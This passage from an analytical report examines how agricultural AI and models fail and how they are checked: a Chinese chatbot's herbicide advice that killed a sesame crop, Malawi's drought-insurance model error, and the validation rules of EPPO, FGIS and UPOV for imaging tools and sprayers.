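Later versions added details and errors. On 3 August, 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) named the app as Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. The state broadcaster CCTV repeated the story on 9 August, according to 潇湘晨报's *大爷听AI洒农药150亩苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The same day, 本地新探's *安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，损失究竟谁承担？* (2026) put the loss at 150,000 yuan, which is exactly 1,000 yuan per mu and so may be a round estimate. The article also blames the pesticide shop for not asking which crop Wu was growing, although its own table lists this as unconfirmed.

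Translation introduced further errors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation from Taiwan that garbled the names of the chemicals, and TechSpot then identified one of them as flufenacet, a different herbicide. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, misreported 150 mu as 150 acres, six times the real area. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* has the right area and lists three news reports, but they don't independently confirm the incident, since two name Litchi News and the third relies on a Taiwanese retelling.

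| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The app's plan included fomesafen | A reporter read the chat log |
| The crop died within a day of spraying | Wu's account |
| Fomesafen killed it | The judgment of dealers and technicians, and the herbicide's known effect |
| The app was Doubao | A post citing a local outlet; AI Incident Database treats the product as unconfirmed |
| Wu lost 150,000 yuan | His own figure, which nobody has audited |
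| He lost 150 acres | Nothing; the translation confused mu with acres |

### A year of good answers

Wu told Litchi News that he doubted the app at first but came to follow it entirely after more than a year of fairly complete answers about when to spray and fertilise. Small print above the chat warned that AI output could contain errors and needed checking, but he had never noticed it. Even users who read such a warning learn little from it, because it appears whether the answer is good or bad.

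A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that the app is safe. If Wu had asked 100 questions and 1% of the app's answers would ruin a crop, he would still have had a 37% chance of avoiding one. Good answers about fertiliser are also weak evidence that the app's answers about herbicides are good. Fertilising a few days too early does almost no harm, so a farmer may never notice that the advice was wrong.

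Whether Wu should have checked the answer depends as much on the stakes as on the record of past answers. Suppose a call to the free farm advice hotline takes time worth 50 yuan and would catch the error. With 150,000 yuan at risk, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of ruin exceeds 1 in 3,000. Wu would have needed about 9,000 answers without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was below that.

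*安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，AI农技建议还能信吗？* (街巷巡游记, 2026), which is labelled as AI-written, advises farmers to ask several AI tools and compare the answers. That is better than asking one, but language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. The pesticide label is a better check because it names the crops for which the product is registered. 本地新探 also recommends trying a mixture on a corner of the field first. In this case the damage appeared so quickly that a test would have delayed the spraying by only a day.

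The case is good evidence that a chatbot's harmful advice can be applied in a field without anyone stopping it. An error rate cannot be calculated from it because nobody has counted the farmers who received sound advice. It is also unclear whether this was a single failure. The app's customer service said that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the web, and that staff would look for the page responsible. If one misleading page caused the error, other sesame growers may have received the same recipe, but only the company's logs could be used to find out how many.

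### The wrong maize in Malawi's drought model

In 2016 a faulty estimate from one model affected the whole of Malawi. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, offers governments drought insurance that pays according to a model's estimate instead of measured losses. The model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to calculate how far the rain met the water needs of a reference crop. It then estimates how many people the shortfall affects and what helping them would cost. The insurer pays if that cost exceeds an agreed threshold.

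For the 2015–16 season, Malawi paid $4.7 million for up to $30 million of insurance cover. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, gives the payout threshold as 1.39 million people affected. The rains started late and then stopped for weeks at a time. The main independent account of what followed is e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government funded.

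| Estimate | People affected |
|---|---|
| Model, middle of the season | 4 million (2 million elsewhere in the same evaluation) |
| Model, end of the season | 20,594 |
| Government, UN agencies and charities, May 2016 | 6.5 million |
| Model, after correction | About 2 million |

The model's estimate fell sharply after heavy rain late in the season. In April 2016, Malawian officials refused to sign the final report because it did not match the ruined crops they had seen. The 20,594 people the model counted were all in two central districts, but field assessments found the worst losses in the south.

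Surveys of farmers then showed that the model assumed the wrong growing period for maize. It used 120 to 140 days, but many farmers had switched to maize that matures in 90 (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The faster maize was flowering during a three-week dry spell and could not recover when the rain returned, although slower maize could still have benefited. The same rainfall therefore led to a worse harvest than before, which is a concept shift.

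The government had contributed to this shift. Because it expected a drought from El Niño, it advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and gave free seed to about 1.8 million people. These preparations made the model less suitable for assessing the drought.

Good results on past seasons had hidden the problem. African Risk Capacity had persuaded officials partly by showing that the model would have triggered payments in earlier droughts. Reeves reports that the agency later suspected it had focused too much on matching those droughts and too little on current farming practice. A leave-one-year-out test would have had the same weakness, because fast-maturing maize had become more common with each recent season.

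e-Pact considered the maize type a significant factor in the failure but could not confirm that it was the full explanation. The unpublished national survey found low yields in both fast and slow maize, and 53% of farmers said that heat had made the dry spells worse, but the model did not include temperature. According to Reeves, the insurer had earlier found that changing the maize type raised the estimate, but not enough to trigger a payment. African Risk Capacity maintained that the model was sound and the input was wrong, and it rejected ActionAid's findings, VOA reports. Neither side was neutral, because the insurer had a product to defend and ActionAid was campaigning against this kind of insurance.

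After the failure, African Risk Capacity asked the World Bank to examine how sensitive the model was to its inputs. In *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView*, Bavandi (2017) varied 15 to 20 inputs for each of three countries, first one at a time and then the most influential ones in combination. He recommended giving every country a list of the three or four inputs with the largest effect. With such a list before the sale, Malawi's officials might have known which assumptions to check in the fields.

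The corrected estimate led to a payment of $8.1 million, which the insurer announced in November 2016 and Malawi received in January 2017. The government's plan had counted on receiving the money in May so that food distribution could start by August. The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. Malawi did not renew the policy for the following season, but it returned later. *Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity Payment Process* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) assesses a payout to Malawi for 2021–22.

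The correction may still have left the payment too small. If the revised policy kept the same threshold and paid in proportion to the excess, each additional million people added about $13 million to the payment, and an estimate of roughly 3.7 million people would have triggered the full $30 million. The official figure was far higher, at 6.5 million, but it also includes people who were hungry because of high food prices or earlier floods, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

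A shared machine-learning model could also fail by applying one wrong assumption to every district, and the fault would probably be harder to find. In the model used for Malawi, the length of the growing season was a number that someone could look up and change, whereas a neural network trained on old harvests can learn the same assumption without storing it anywhere an official could inspect. Malawi also had its own count of hungry people and enough influence to dispute the result, even though the insurer had no set procedure for reviewing results. A single farmer insured under the same model would have had little chance of overturning the result.

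### A shared weakness in maize and an outdated blight rule

In 1970, southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop. Most of the crop shared one type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother. Seed companies used this "Texas" cytoplasm because it stopped plants from producing pollen, so workers no longer had to remove the tassels by hand when making hybrid seed. It also made the plants highly sensitive to a toxin from one race of the blight fungus. Farmers had bought many different hybrids from competing companies, but this variety did not protect them because the hybrids shared the same weakness.

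Farm apps from different companies can likewise depend on the same base model or the same public photographs. The maize case also shows that a local warning can go unheeded. In 1961, nine years before the American epidemic, researchers in the Philippines reported that maize with this cytoplasm was unusually susceptible.

The comparison does not hold for spread or repair. The fungus multiplied in each infected field and sent spores to the next, while a software error can reach every user at once but does not grow within a field. Seed companies needed time to produce enough seed with normal cytoplasm, whereas a developer can withdraw a faulty model within a day if someone has noticed the fault.

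Britain's potato growers shared a warning rule that gradually stopped matching outbreaks of late blight. The Smith Period, which dates from the 1950s, signalled a risk after two consecutive days that each had a minimum temperature of at least 10 °C and at least 11 hours of 90% relative humidity. But growers found blight where no Smith Period had occurred. Researchers at the James Hutton Institute compared recorded outbreaks with the weather before them, and in 2017 the Hutton Criteria replaced the rule. The new criteria keep the temperature threshold but require only six humid hours a day.

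Any weather that meets the old rule also meets the new one, so the change could only add warnings, as a lower cut-off does.

The Smith Period's missed warnings affected everyone who relied on it, much as a shared model's would. Researchers could correct the rule because people had recorded outbreaks whether or not a warning came first, and few disease apps have comparable records. The researchers could also see which threshold was too strict, which is much harder with a neural network. Many growers spray against blight on a regular schedule, so a missed warning did not necessarily mean a missed spray.

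### Why so few cases surface

Reports of similar harm from machine learning on farms are hard to find. *豆包误判蘑菇导致用户中毒* (第一财经, June 2026) covers a Douyin executive's response to a claim that Doubao misidentified a mushroom and a user was poisoned, but that case did not involve a crop. 本地新探 states that no farmer in China has won compensation for bad AI advice, but concedes that no public collection of cases supports this. Private settlements would not appear in public records.

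The Chuzhou case was unusually easy to notice because the crop died overnight and Wu had the app's recommendation on his phone. If a disease app reports that an infected field is healthy, the damage appears weeks later, when the farmer could just as easily blame rain, poor seed or a late spray. An error shared across farms may be even harder to recognise than a single one, because the weather is the obvious explanation when every farm in a district loses part of its crop in the same season.

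Evidence of an error tends to stay with the vendor, which may hold the photograph, the model's confidence and the software version, while the farmer remembers only the answer. Asking again may not reproduce the error, because an update can replace the model before anyone investigates, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

Suppose wrong advice from a machine learning tool causes 1,000 farms to lose part of their crop every year. If one farmer in 20 suspects the tool, one in ten of those has kept the evidence, and one in ten of those goes to a journalist, the public will hear of one case every two years. The number of published incidents is therefore almost useless for estimating how many have occurred.

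Comparing many farms could reveal losses that no individual farmer can trace to a tool. With the variation in yields assumed earlier for trials of digital advice, a 5% loss is undetectable on any one farm, but it would probably be detectable in a comparison of 1,000 farms that use a tool with 1,000 similar farms that don't. The analysis would require both the vendor's list of users and harvest records, and one organization seldom holds both.

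## How officials validate models that measure crops and grain

Because so few failures on farms come to light, thorough testing before deployment is very important. Officials decide how some measuring tools must be tested. Pesticide makers use field trials to show that their products work, and regulators have to trust the disease scores from those trials. Rice buyers pay more for unbroken kernels, and plant breeders get exclusive rights to a variety only if examiners can tell it apart from existing ones. A camera and a model can now replace a trained person for many of these measurements. Apps that advise farmers and software that controls sprayers instead fall under pesticide, machinery and AI law.

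### The European standard for pesticide trials

In September 2024, the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), an intergovernmental body, approved *Adoption of digital technology for data generation for the efficacy evaluation* (2024), a standard numbered PP 1/333. It covers drones, cameras and software that assess crops in pesticide trials, whether or not they use machine learning. The trials follow Good Experimental Practice, a quality system with accredited trial organisations and auditors. EPPO (2022) reports that a workshop of 72 people from 17 countries had urgently called for such a standard.

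The standard separates three checks that everyday language tends to mix up.

| Check | What it establishes | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The tool works for its intended use on a known set of data | Developer | During development |
| Verification | The tool agrees with trained assessors in real trials | Provider, using tests by independent users | Before use in official trials |
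| Calibration | The camera or other hardware works within its specification | Trial organisation | Regularly |

EPPO leaves validation to the developer, who chooses the data, the method and the pass mark. The standard therefore would not prevent a developer from validating a tool on pictures that overlap with its training data. Verification is the main protection against this, because it uses data from trials run under Good Experimental Practice and its testers must be independent of the developer.

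The provider then writes a verification report that lists the crop, the pest, the hardware, the software version and the instructions for taking pictures. The report also lists the conditions under which the provider guarantees accuracy, such as a range of pest pressure or light, and those where the tool failed or was not tested. A trial organisation may use the tool only within that scope, and auditors can ask for the report and its supporting data.

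Verification needs at least 60 data points from at least three trials. Experienced assessors score the same material that the tool scores, preferably on the same day, and their scores are the reference values.

| Type of reading | Example | Measure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of larvae | R² | 0.85 |
| Yes or no | Whether a plant is infested | Accuracy | 0.85 |
| Category or rank | Type of leaf discoloration | Cohen's kappa | 0.7 |

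Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In EPPO's example, the tool and the assessor agree on four of five potato leaves. Given how often each used each category, they would agree 32% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.71, which narrowly passes.

### How much 60 data points can prove

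A yes-or-no tool passes if it gets at least 51 of 60 cases right. If the cases are independent, the 95% interval for the true accuracy of a tool that scores exactly 51 runs from about 74% to 92%. A tool that is right 80% of the time would pass about 21% of such tests, and one that is right 90% of the time would fail about 7%.

The cases are unlikely to be independent, because plots in one trial share a variety, the weather, the light and often the assessor. The formula for errors shared between farms applies here. If the 20 points within each trial have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 points carry about as much information as 12 independent ones (60 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)). The table shows how this number changes when the provider spreads the same 60 points over more trials.

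| Arrangement | Equivalent independent points | 95% interval around a score of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trials of 20 points | 12 | 58% to 96% |
| 6 trials of 10 points | 21 | 65% to 95% |
| 12 trials of 5 points | 33 | 69% to 93% |
| 60 trials of 1 point | 60 | 74% to 92% |

Scoring more plots in the same three trials adds little information, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 15 independent points. This limit assumes a correlation of 0.2, and providers could estimate the actual correlation from their own verification data.

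EPPO requires enough points and trials to suit the tool and represent the variability of the conditions in which people will use it, even if that means exceeding the minimum. The report template has a column for the number of tests under each condition, so an auditor could see if a provider had tested only in sunshine. But the standard gives no method for deciding how many tests are enough, and many providers will probably treat the minimum of 60 points and three trials as the target.

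### What the thresholds let through

The useless tool from the first section would pass the accuracy threshold, because it scored 95% by labeling every field healthy when 5% were diseased. Its kappa would be zero, since chance agreement is also 95%, but EPPO uses kappa only for readings with categories or ranks. Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity would exclude the tool if the test included enough infested plants, but a sample of 60 plants at 5% infestation contains only three infested plants.

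The standard's formula for kappa counts every disagreement between ranked scores equally. On a scale from 1 to 9, scoring an 8 as a 9 counts against a tool as much as scoring a 1 as a 9.

R² has a different weakness. The trial is meant to measure a pesticide's efficacy, and R² does not measure how accurately a tool estimates it. Trials usually express efficacy as the percentage by which the pesticide reduces disease compared with unsprayed plots. Suppose half the plots are unsprayed and have 40% of their leaf area diseased, and the sprayed half have 10%. The true efficacy is then 75%. The table shows three faulty tools, with R² calculated by the formula in the standard's appendix.

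| Tool | Unsprayed plots | Sprayed plots | Efficacy | R² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to every reading | 45% | 15% | 67% | 0.89 | Pass |
| Halves every reading | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.06 | Fail |
| Misses half the disease on sprayed leaves | 40% | 5% | 88% | 0.94 | Pass |

The tool with the best score overstates the pesticide's efficacy the most, and the only tool that measures it correctly fails. The third fault is realistic because spray deposits can change how leaves look, as the copper coating did in the Spanish apple orchard. Verification could reveal such a fault if the provider reported errors separately for sprayed and unsprayed plots, but the standard does not require separate reporting.

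It is also not entirely clear which R² applies. The main text refers to regression analysis, which fits the best straight line through the readings, so the tool that halves every reading would score a perfect 1. The appendix formula compares each reading directly with the reference value, so any consistent error lowers the score. Providers should use the appendix formula and say so in the report, since the same data can pass under one version and fail under the other.

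Pooling trials can raise R² further. Suppose three trials have average disease levels of 10%, 35% and 60%, and plots within each trial vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points. A tool that predicted the trial average for every plot would reach an R² of 0.87, even though its predictions would be the same for sprayed and unsprayed plots in a trial. The yield models that scored well by learning which districts produce most had the same advantage. Calculating R² within each trial would remove the effect of differences between trials.

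The reference values also contain errors. If 15% of the variance in the assessors' scores is random error, even a perfect tool will reach an R² of only about 0.85. A provider could estimate the size of this error by having two assessors score some plots independently, which would also show whether the tool differs from an assessor more than assessors differ from each other.

### Repeat checks and a shared test set

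After verification, users have to check regularly that the tool still performs at least as well as the accepted method. EPPO doesn't specify how often to check or how many plots to use. The trial organisation records the software version with each assessment so it can trace which readings a faulty version affected.

The 2022 workshop suggested that companies might share one dataset for validation. This would make their results comparable and help small developers who cannot afford their own trials. But tools tuned to the same pictures could make the same errors. An independent body could reduce this risk by holding back part of the dataset and replacing some of it each season.

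Pesticide companies have an interest in how strict these tests are. EPPO lists employees of BASF and Corteva in its expert group on digital technologies, alongside regulators, researchers and firms that run trials. The industry members have useful practical knowledge, and regulators and public institutes hold most of the seats. Since 2025 the group has been selecting vegetation indices from a database of more than 500. These indices combine light measurements into a rough score of plant health.

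### An American approval for one type of rice

In the United States, the Federal Grain Inspection Service (FGIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, tests devices itself before inspectors may use them for official grades. Under its *Procedure and Submission Guidelines for the Evaluation of Technology* (2022), a manufacturer first submits a proposal that covers the need for the device, its accuracy, quality control, automation, testing time and cost. If FGIS accepts the proposal, the manufacturer supplies a validation study covering the full range of the quality being measured.

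FGIS then does its own checks of whether the device's average result agrees with the reference method, whether one device repeats its results, and whether different devices and laboratories agree with each other. A device that passes receives a certificate of conformance, which FGIS can revoke. FGIS's *Official Agency Participation in Inspection and Weighing Research and Development Activities* (2025) prohibits results from unapproved devices on official certificates and directs agencies to label such devices "Not for Official Use".

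FGIS's *Approval of Cgrain Equipment for Determining Whole Kernels* (2026) shows how narrow an approval can be. The notice, dated 27 April, allows inspectors to use the Cgrain analyser to measure the percentage of whole kernels in medium grain rice from California and surrounding areas. It does not cover long grain rice or medium grain rice from other regions. FGIS also did not approve the kernel-sorting function available on one model in the range.

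The inspector pours a 40-gram portion of milled rice into a vibrating bowl, which feeds the kernels one at a time past a camera. Mirrors provide side views, and a neural network classifies each kernel. FGIS began evaluating the machine in 2023 to replace an ageing one. It first granted conditional approval, and concluded that the machine's results were equivalent to those of its Board of Appeals and Review, the final authority on grades. The notice does not give the number of samples, varieties or harvests behind this conclusion.

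Small errors matter because they affect the price. USDA (2025) valued whole kernels of medium and short grain rice at $12.60 per hundredweight in November 2025 and broken ones at $9.19. Overstating whole kernels by 0.74 percentage points would add about $560 to the value of 1,000 tonnes of milled rice. That amount is hardly worth appealing on a single load, but an error in the network would benefit the same party in every sale.

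### Acceptance tests, daily checks and master instruments

Every new machine must pass an acceptance test on nine standard samples, three in each of three quality ranges. The operator runs each sample twice and compares the six readings in each range with values established in advance. The limits below are in percentage points.

| Whole kernels | Largest average difference | Largest standard deviation of the differences |
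|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 80% to 95% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Below 80% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Separate limits for bias and spread are better than a single R². Six readings are enough for this purpose because the machine's random error is small. If the differences in the middle range are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.43, a machine with a true bias of 0.5 points will meet the bias limit about 91% of the time, and one with a bias of 1 point will meet it about 7% of the time. Repeat readings of one sample are not fully independent, so the actual test is somewhat weaker. Operators repeat the test whenever they move the machine or make a repair that could affect the results.

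FGIS based the limits on data from "X number of Cgrain instruments", according to the notice, which was apparently issued without the actual number. The notice also gives two different numbers of daily check samples per set and two conflicting accounts of how many samples to send in each week.

The operator starts each day by testing the machine on check samples containing about 70%, 85% and 98% whole kernels. The reading for the middle sample must be within 0.5 points of its average from five earlier readings. If a sample fails twice, the operator tries a spare to see whether the sample or the machine has changed. If the machine fails on the spare too, it cannot do official work until it passes again.

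The daily check detects sudden changes better than slow ones because the machine's own readings set the permitted range, and FGIS replaces the samples every month. A machine whose readings rose by 0.4 points a month could pass every day and still be 2.4 points too high after six months.

Weekly comparisons should catch such drift. Each location sends market samples from high, middle and low quality ranges, and FGIS runs them on two master instruments in Kansas City. Staff look for trends and for larger differences than expected, although the notice sets no numerical limit.

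None of these comparisons would reveal an error in the network itself, because the masters use the same one. If a new variety had naturally short kernels that the network counted as broken, making every machine read 2 points too low, the field machines would still agree with the masters. The best chance of finding the error is a monthly check in which FGIS staff sort samples by hand. For an agency with one machine, they check four samples. If the variety makes up a tenth of the crop, four random samples have a 34% chance of including it, and six months of samples have a 92% chance. Staff would still have to recognise the cause, and the form for the weekly samples has no column for the variety.

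### When inspectors learn from the instrument

FGIS now trains its inspectors to agree with the Cgrain machine because the machine gives more consistent results than people do, both on repeated runs and between locations. Inspectors' grading diverges over time, so a fixed standard would make grades fairer across the country. But an instrument can be consistently wrong, like the pod counter that undercounts dark-leaved lines in every plot.

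Inspectors may adopt the machine's errors and stop being an independent check on it. Suppose the machine reads 2 points too low, and inspectors who start out correct close a fifth of the remaining gap each month. After a year, their readings differ from the machine's by 0.14 points. Monitoring would show excellent agreement, although the machine would still read 2 points too low.

FGIS has kept two safeguards. The Board of Appeals and Review regularly checks the master instruments against its own visual results on randomly chosen samples. A seller who disputes a grade can request two reviews. The first uses the Cgrain where one is available, so it may correct a mistake made at the original location but would repeat an error in the network. The second and final review is a board appeal, in which staff sort the kernels by hand.

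These safeguards work only while the board's own staff do not learn from the machine. To protect their independence, FGIS could keep a collection of kernels, or photographs of them, that the board classified before the change, and test the board's staff on it each year. Whole kernels are a fairly safe place to start, because American standards define a whole kernel as one at least three quarters the length of an unbroken kernel, so anyone can check a disputed kernel with a ruler. Damage from heat or mould is more a matter of judgment, so inspectors who had come to follow the machine's classifications would have less to correct them.

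FGIS is already working on such judgments. It has research agreements with the company Videometer on corn damage and with Cgrain on wheat damage, according to the Grain Inspection Advisory Committee's *Summary of Meeting* (2026). The committee advises FGIS, and its members include grain traders, inspectors and academics. In its *Recommendation on Grain Grading Technology* (2026), adopted in January without opposition, the committee urges FGIS to identify about ten policy, regulatory and procedural areas for discussion before making formal decisions on visual grading systems. The committee discussed training standards, tolerances and the wording of certificates.

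At the same meeting, Derek Vote of the Department of Agriculture described lessons from decades of grading beef by instrument. Early approval standards were unrealistic because nobody had first measured how much human graders varied. Controlled pilots did not prepare the system for everything that happened in real packing plants. He recommended gradual introduction, conditional approvals and records of when people override the machine.

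Monitoring requires staff, and the FGIS division that maintains the Cgrain network and the master instruments shrank from 59 people in 2024 to 36 in 2026. The division has to test samples from every Cgrain location each week, and approvals for corn and wheat would add many more.

### Image analysis in variety testing

Before granting a breeder rights to a variety, examiners grow it and check that it is distinct from known varieties, uniform and stable. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV) publishes guidance for these tests. *TGP Documents* (2016) contains a section on image analysis that UPOV's technical committee agreed to add. UPOV adopted a later edition of the full guidance, *Trial Design and Techniques Used in the Examination of Distinctness* (2022), in October of that year.

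The 2016 text treats image analysis as an "advanced ruler". Examiners should also be able to assess by eye or by hand any characteristic that a computer measures, so that an office without the software can still reproduce a disputed result. Examiners control the lighting and place an object of known size, such as a coin, in the picture to convert pixels to millimetres. They can then plot computer measurements against hand measurements and compare the points with the line y = x. If a tool halved every length, the points would still form a straight line, but they would not fall on y = x.

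UPOV also addresses bias that depends on the genotype, which neither PP 1/333 nor the Cgrain notice mentions. A computer needs a more exact definition of a trait than a person does, and the new definition may change the result for some varieties but not for most. For example, software for onions defined the top of the bulb as the point where its shoulder bends. UPOV calls for a special check for such differences. When software separates parts of a plant, such as a bean pod and its stem, examiners should test it on many genotypes from the reference collection. UPOV sets no pass mark for any of these comparisons.

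Newer tools do more than measure length and shape. UPOV's *Report* (2026) on a June meeting about testing methods describes software from Argentina that identifies soybean varieties from images. Its identifications agreed sufficiently well with DNA markers for the varieties in its training data, but it would need calibration for others. Argentina plans to use the software for market checks and to follow up with DNA tests when it finds no match or a different variety from the one declared, which limits false accusations. But a mislabelled seed lot that the software wrongly accepts would not get a DNA test, so inspectors should also test a random sample of accepted lots.

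In South Korea, software suggests a colour from the standard chart and an examiner confirms it. UPOV's *Report* (2026) on a meeting about agricultural crops, also in June, describes a Chinese system that photographs maize in open fields, and notes that changing light makes colour harder to judge there. Members at the methods meeting agreed that UPOV could develop guidance on additional techniques, and asked China and several other members to identify the gaps. The EU's Community Plant Variety Office takes part in these meetings but does not appear to have separate rules for image analysis.

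The International Seed Testing Association's *Advanced Technology Application for Seed Testing* (2025) advises accredited seed laboratories on developing and verifying computer vision for tasks such as sorting seeds by species and assessing seedlings.

### New regions, seasons and software versions

The three procedures respond differently when conditions or software change.

| Change | EPPO, pesticide trials | FGIS, Cgrain | UPOV, image analysis |
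|---|---|---|---|
| New region | Allowed if its conditions are within the verified range | Needs a new approval | No specific rule |
| New season | Regular accuracy checks, with no set interval | Weekly market samples and monthly sorting by hand | Comparison with hand measurements, with no set interval |
| New software version | Version recorded; new verification after a significant deviation | Maker reports changes that could affect results; FGIS may require a new evaluation | No specific rule |

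FGIS has the clearest rule on regions, because an inspector can tell at once whether rice comes from the approved area. EPPO's approach is more flexible, since distant regions may have similar weather and varieties while neighbouring ones differ. But it works only if the provider lists the conditions that matter. If a report covers temperature and light but not variety, a user would get no warning about a new variety with fainter lesions.

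Testing before approval can cover only a few seasons, and PP 1/333 does not require its three trials to take place in different years. If a fault appears in one season in five, three trials in the same season have an 80% chance of missing it, and three trials in separate seasons have a 51% chance. Checks during use are therefore essential. FGIS has the most complete system of checks, which uses fresh samples from each harvest. The Cgrain notice contains no yearly test of the network against a new harvest, but FGIS goes further for some other instruments. Its *Program Notices* (2026) lists a July notice on collecting samples to verify moisture meters for the 2026 crop, and under the technology guidelines, makers of near-infrared instruments may have to show accuracy over several crop years.

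Software updates are the weakest point in all three procedures. Under PP 1/333, the provider supplies the latest version and the user chooses a suitable one, but an update requires a new verification only after someone notices that the readings have changed. FGIS relies on the manufacturer to judge which changes could affect results, although its own staff help maintain the Cgrain network. The notice does not identify the approved version of the network, so an outsider could not tell whether a machine was still running it.

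Providers could test an update with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored images, for which trained people have already recorded the right answers, but someone has to keep those images. The EPPO workshop concluded that the raw data of a trial are the assessment results, not the images, so a trial organisation might reasonably delete the images. The Cgrain machine backs up its images every night but deletes the oldest if the drive fills up and nobody has moved them. According to UPOV's text, stored images allow examiners to compare varieties again in case of doubt. Keeping a few hundred images from each season and region, with their hand measurements, would let officials test every later version on unusual years as well as ordinary ones.

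## Rules for software that advises farmers or controls a sprayer

American inspectors could not use the Cgrain analyser for official grades until the government had tested it, but an app that recommends herbicides needs no such test. In the United States, the European Union and India, pesticide law covers the chemical. The EU also regulates farm machinery and AI, but its list of high-risk AI uses leaves out most farming. None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for a disease app or a weed detector. The closest is an EU rule requiring sprayer makers to test whether their machines put pesticide where it should go.

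### American law covers the pesticide and its label

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act requires companies to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. The label lists the crops, doses and conditions of use, and anyone who uses the product in a way that conflicts with the label breaks federal law. The act makes no exception for people who followed bad advice. If Wu had grown his sesame in Texas and treated it with a fomesafen product whose label did not list sesame, he would have broken the law in addition to losing his crop.

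Bad advice can also be legal. An app that mistakes one wheat disease for another may recommend a fungicide that is registered for wheat but doesn't work against the disease in the field. The label allows the spray, but the farmer pays for it and still loses yield.

The act also regulates pest-control devices, but its definition of a device excludes equipment for applying pesticides when it is sold separately from them. A spot sprayer and its detection model therefore need no registration.

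### Runoff points for spraying less of a field

The EPA gives farmers credit for precision spraying. To protect endangered species, some pesticide labels require farmers to earn a certain number of points by taking measures against runoff. Farmers choose the measures from EPA's *Mitigation Menu*, which the agency updated in September 2026. Spraying only part of a field, with a smart sprayer or by other means, earns the following points.

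| Share of the field left unsprayed | Points |
|---|---|
| 10% to under 30% | 2 |
| 30% to under 60% | 3 |
| 60% or more | 4 |

A farmer needs at most nine points. A farmer with a flat field (2 points) in a county with medium runoff risk (2 points) who keeps a record of the measures (1 point) already has five. Using a sprayer that leaves 60% of the field untreated earns the other four.

The farmer does not have to prove that the sprayer finds weeds. EPA's *Mitigation Menu Measure Descriptions* advises only that the treated area be large enough to control the pest and manage resistance. This makes sense for limiting runoff, since herbicide that stays in the tank can't wash into a stream. But as with John Deere's fee, ground counts as unsprayed whether it had no weeds or the camera missed them. In the Arkansas trial, the highest and lowest settings would both have earned three points, although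 the lowest left four times as many Palmer amaranth plants.

Farmers also have to plan their points before they spray, without knowing how many weeds the cameras will find. A farmer who needs four points for a weedy field has a reason to choose a lower sensitivity setting.

Spot treatments of up to 1,000 square feet need no runoff points. That is about 0.2% of a ten-acre field, so few smart sprayers will qualify. For orchards, the menu includes a separate credit against spray drift. Halving the dose normally shrinks the required buffer zone by 25%, but the reduction is 50% if sensors shut off the nozzles where there are no trees.

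### What European sprayer inspections leave out

The EU's Sustainable Use Directive has required professional pesticide users to follow integrated pest management since 2014. *Decision Support Systems in Integrated Pest and Disease Management* (2025) explains that, under the directive, farmers should monitor pests, where possible with scientifically sound warning and forecasting systems, and should decide on treatment using thresholds suited to the region, crop and weather. The directive does not say who should check that a warning system is scientifically sound, and it sets no maximum error rate. The review adds that farmers and advisers who use decision support still have a duty to inspect the field.

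The directive also requires regular inspections of sprayers, now at least every three years. ISO's inspection standard for boom sprayers (2025) covers the sprayer's condition. *Test procedures for Spot Sprayers* (2024) tried this approach on the Ecorobotix ARA and found that inspectors can apply most of it to machines that recognise weeds. But existing procedures do not cover the detection system.

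Testers from Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands have looked for ways to fill this gap. The Dutch testers placed QR codes under the cameras of the ARA, a spot sprayer with 156 nozzles 4 cm apart, to see whether the right nozzles opened. Anken, Kramer and Kole, in *Sprayertest for Spot Sprayers*, note that this checks only whether nozzles open and close in the right place, so a machine that could not tell a dock plant from clover would pass. Swiss researchers used real dock plants on brown paper and a fluorescent tracer that showed where the spray had landed, which is a much better test but takes more work. Anken and colleagues left open whether inspections should require a minimum accuracy.

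In *New spraying technologies and their impact on sprayer inspection*, presented at the same workshop, Wegener (2023) asked whether weed sensors should be inspected and, if so, how. He described a "huge gap" between the number of new technologies and the capacity to inspect them. Inspectors were already making allowances for simpler faults. In Germany, a sprayer with worn-out pulsing valves still received its inspection sticker, with a note that the valve system did not work properly. Member states had until November 2016 to inspect every sprayer in professional use at least once, but SPISE's *Workshops* records that about two years later most could not guarantee they had done so.

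A camera test every three years would also miss many software changes, because a sprayer that receives a new model each spring would run three versions between inspections. Bjugstad's *Challenges regarding the use of new spraying technologies* describes a quicker check by the Norwegian company Kilter, whose robot sprays plastic plants or water-sensitive paper, photographs the result and writes a report. A farmer could run such a test every morning and catch a dirty lens or a blocked nozzle. It would be a poor test of how the sprayer handles real weeds, because a model that recognises a plastic plant can still confuse a pigweed with a young soybean.

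### Official listings for drift

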